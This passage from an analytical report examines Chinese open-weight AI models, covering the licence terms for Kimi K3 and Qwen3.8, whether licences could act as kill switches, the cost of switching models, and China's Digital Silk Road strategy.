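The 80 per cent figure comes from Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, quoted in The Economist in 2025. It covers only start-ups that pitched to the firm and used open models, and Casado later explained that these were just 20 to 30 per cent of applicants. CIW's *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains* multiplies the two figures to get 16 to 24 per cent of all applicants.

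The corrected figure is only one investor's impression of the start-ups that sought funding from one firm. It also doesn't show that those start-ups "rely" on the models, since a company can use Qwen for one minor feature and Claude for everything else. Even so, about a fifth would be a large share for products that had hardly any American users two years earlier.

### Licences that developers cannot easily take back

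The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences are both permissive, but Apache adds rules on patents and on marking changed files. Apache is explicitly irrevocable for users who follow its terms. The MIT licence doesn't mention withdrawal, but lawyers generally think that a developer can't withdraw it from people who already have a copy and keep to the terms. DeepSeek can publish its next model under stricter terms, but the terms for R1 will stay as they are.

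Moonshot and Alibaba have both tightened the terms on their largest models. Under the July 2025 licence for Kimi K2, very large businesses only had to display the model's name. A year later, Moonshot dropped the words "modified MIT" from the licence for K3 and required large hosts to sign a separate agreement (Willison, 2026).

Moonshot AI counts a company as a host only if its customers get real control over the model's inputs or training. A host needs an agreement if it and its affiliates together have more than $20 million in revenue from any source. Interconnected calls that threshold "comically low", because nearly every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. A company that builds K3 into a specific feature of its own product needs no agreement, but it must display the model's name if the product is big enough. Purely internal use is exempt from both the agreement and the display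 requirement.

Alibaba followed in August 2026. Its licence for the largest Qwen3.8 model has a threshold of $50 million over twelve months and covers sellers of "AI work assistants" as well as model hosts, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. Internal use is again exempt. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) describes the terms as an attempt to protect Alibaba's platform from competitors. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B, which far more people can run, still has the Apache licence.

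| Licence | Example | Who needs the developer's permission |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | DeepSeek R1 | Nobody |
| Apache 2.0 | Qwen3.8-27B | Nobody |
| Kimi K3 licence | Kimi K3 | Companies that sell access to the model and have over $20 million in yearly revenue |
| Qwen3.8-Max licence | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Model hosts and sellers of AI work assistants with over $50 million in yearly revenue |
| Tencent's territorial licences | Several Hunyuan models | Anyone in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea |

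Some licences set terms for derivative models. One of MiniMax's requires anyone who uses the company's model to train another, and then distributes the result, to begin the new model's name with "MiniMax". If people obeyed such terms, the renamed derivatives that worry the House chairmen would be much easier to find.

### Whether a licence can work as a kill switch

CEPA argues that companies adopting Chinese models bind themselves to contracts "written under, and shaped by, Chinese regulation". It worries about legal entanglements and political manipulation "at the margins". More alarmingly, a Chinese developer could declare a foreign company in breach of the licence and force it to stop using the model.

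One of CEPA's two examples doesn't support even the milder worry. CEPA objects that DeepSeek's licence for V3 left out a ban, common in licences of this type, on using AI in justice, policing and asylum decisions. The omission may be irresponsible, but it gives DeepSeek less control over its users. The MIT and Apache licences also lack this ban. Forkast describes DeepSeek's own licence as perpetual and irrevocable, and DeepSeek switched to the MIT licence for R1.

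A better example is one of Tencent's licences, which forbids any use that goes against the "social ethics and moral standards" of other countries. CEPA points out that a very similar phrase appears in a Chinese regulation that also demands a "correct political direction". A newspaper that used a model under this licence to write about Taiwan could conceivably breach it.

Tencent would then have to enforce the clause. CEPA says any dispute would go to Chinese courts, which is true of some licences. Alibaba's licence for Qwen2.5-72B, for example, gives the courts in Hangzhou exclusive jurisdiction and requires users to delete the model if the agreement ends. But the MIT and Apache licences name no court. Moonshot AI's licence for K3 also names no court, and it has no termination clause.

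A Hangzhou court's judgment would seriously threaten a company with an office, customers or money in China. A newspaper in Denver with none of these could probably ignore it unless Alibaba persuaded an American court to enforce it. Most American states let their courts recognise foreign judgments for money, but the law they usually apply doesn't cover orders to stop using something, and a judge can refuse recognition if the foreign courts are not impartial. A developer could instead sue for copyright infringement in the United States. It would first have to discover that the newspaper was running the model, and then show that copyright protects weights, which is unsettled.

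Model hosts are much more exposed. Fireworks or a large cloud company can't hide that it sells K3, and it probably wants to stay on good terms with Moonshot because its customers will ask for the next model. Moonshot could refuse to sign or renew an agreement, and the Chinese government could tell it to. The host would then have to stop offering K3 or risk a lawsuit.

Hosts also pass conditions on to their customers. Databricks, an American data company that offers Kimi models, forbids customers to use the models or their output to build competing AI. It can enforce this by closing a customer's account.

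A licence can therefore cut off some hosted access to K3, but a company that uses the model internally can keep running it on rented GPUs. This would be expensive but legal, because Moonshot exempted internal use. CEPA names no case in which a Chinese developer has enforced a licence against a foreign user. It recommends neutral courts, such as those in Singapore or London, and asks governments to watch for abuse. Both suggestions are sensible, but a buyer can avoid most of the problem now by choosing a model with an MIT or Apache licence.

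### The copy in hand and the next version

Alibaba stopped publishing the weights of its best models in late 2025, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. It released two medium-sized Qwen 3.6 models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, but kept the strongest version for its own service. It also kept Qwen3.7-Max closed, presenting it to business customers in Singapore as a proprietary model (Computer Weekly's *Alibaba unveils Qwen 3.7 Max at inaugural Singapore conference*).

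Alibaba's decision to keep its best model closed did not affect the Qwen models that people had already downloaded. Companies that wanted the best model had to pay for Alibaba's API and send Alibaba their data. They had good alternatives, since DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 all came out with open weights during the same period.

In August 2026 Alibaba returned to releasing open weights for its top models with Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. It also sells a version that, according to Qwen's model card, adds image input, the option to answer without reasoning first, a default context window of up to a million tokens, and built-in tools. Alibaba can thus attract developers with the open weights while giving them a reason to pay for the extra features.

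How much a user loses by keeping an old copy depends on the work. The same model card compares Qwen3.8-Max with Qwen3.7-Max, its closed predecessor. The score rose from 21.6 to 56.6 on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, but only from 92.4 to 92.6 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. These are Alibaba's own results, but the contrast is believable because developers have recently put most of their effort into agents that write software. A company selling a coding assistant could lose its customers within months if its model stopped improving, while one that uses a model to sort invoices might not notice for years.

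Competition protects users only when one developer acts alone. If Beijing limited open releases in general, all Chinese developers could stop releasing new open models at about the same time, and users would have to turn to Amazon's Ergo or another non-Chinese model. Users who want new versions therefore depend mostly on Chinese developers as a group, and this dependence is only as serious as the gap between those developers' models and the best open model from elsewhere.

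### What it costs to switch

A company that has customised its model has more to redo if it switches to another. If it retrained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on three passes through 100 million tokens of its own documents, the training took about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, at six operations per parameter per token. An H100 chip running at a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about 40 hours to do this. At $2 an hour per chip, a rate inferred from Hyperstack's prices, repeating the training on another model would cost about $80, and fifty attempts would cost about $4,000.

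Staff time costs far more. The company still has its documents, but the changes that training made to Qwen's weights don't work in a model with a different design, so the engineers have to repeat the training and find new settings. They also have to rewrite prompts that were tuned to Qwen, check that the new model calls the company's other software correctly, and test the results. DoorDash's estimate of six months for a model built into a larger system is a useful reference for the high end. The table is based on a cost of $20,000 a month per engineer, including overheads.

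| Situation | Likely work | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model from an inference provider | One engineer for one to four weeks, mostly testing | $5,000 to $20,000 |
| Model retrained on the company's own data | Two engineers for two to three months | $80,000 to $120,000 |
| Retrained model built into a larger system | Two to four engineers for six months | $240,000 to $480,000 |

These figures are rough, and some companies would pay much more. A bank may need approval from its risk department and its regulator to switch. A company such as Cursor or Harvey, whose product is largely a retrained model, may have spent far more on computing and on specialists who wrote and graded training examples. For most others, switching would be annoying but affordable. It costs least when engineers have kept their training data and tests in order, because they can reuse both with any model.

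Users on OpenRouter, few of whom have customised a model, have switched quickly. Meta's share of open-model traffic there fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero by August, counting only the ten most popular models. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash came out in December 2025 and had 27.2 per cent by January 2026. Developers who build on a model switch more slowly. Meta's share of new derivatives peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024 and was still 11 per cent in February 2026, although Meta had released little in the meantime. Llama still lost its lead, which suggests that Qwen could lose its own within a year or two if a better model appeared.

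### Free weights and the Digital Silk Road

Governments outside the United States and China often see open weights as a way to depend less on both. In the Lawfare article *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) accepts that the files give users real control, but argues that they lead countries towards the cloud services, chips and training that Chinese companies sell around the free models. Sharma compares this with the way Huawei and ZTE built telephone networks in poorer countries on cheap Chinese credit. In 2006 ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion for a national network. Ethiopia got the network, but lost so much bargaining power that it later had to bring in Huawei as a second supplier to regain some.

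Rai reports that Alibaba sells Qwen through its cloud platform to businesses in Southeast Asia and Africa. Alibaba Cloud has announced its first data centres in Brazil, France and the Netherlands, and more in places including Mexico, Malaysia and Dubai. Huawei opened a cloud region in Egypt together with an Arabic language model, and has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. Sharma reports that eight Chinese chipmakers were running DeepSeek's newest model on their hardware the day it was released.

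There is less evidence that free weights bring in paying customers. The examples above show what Chinese companies have offered, but not how many customers came for the free weights and stayed for the paid services. Moonshot's API revenue has reportedly tripled since K3 came out, but K3 was also much better than its predecessors. A convincing test would compare organisations that adopted Qwen's weights with similar ones that didn't, and see which later bought more from Alibaba Cloud.

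The weights don't require Chinese equipment either. vLLM's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B* gives instructions for running Alibaba's largest model on chips from the American companies Nvidia and AMD. Sharma writes that moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days. Ethiopia could not have moved its network to another company's equipment that quickly. Sharma describes the dependence so far as "shallow", and mainly warns about what could happen if local engineers learn only Chinese tools and each new model runs a little better on Chinese chips.

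Sharma cites Malaysia as an example of a country that values open weights as "something you can control". In 2025 Malaysia announced a sovereign AI system that would run DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Malaysia controlled the model in the sense that neither Beijing nor Washington could have deleted its copy, but it needed someone else's chips to run it, and the United States objected to its choice of Huawei's.

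Other governments have kept alternatives available. The main regional models in Southeast Asia are built on a mixture of American and Chinese models, so their developers already know how to work with both. South Korea has picked five domestic groups, including LG and Naver, to build competitive models, according to Hugging Face, and three Korean models were among the site's most popular in February 2026. Few countries have companies that could build such models.

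Sharma finds that sovereign AI projects in Africa rely heavily on American clouds and grants. An African ministry that runs Qwen on an American cloud can keep its copy of the model whatever Alibaba decides, but it depends on Chinese developers for the next version and on an American company for the servers.
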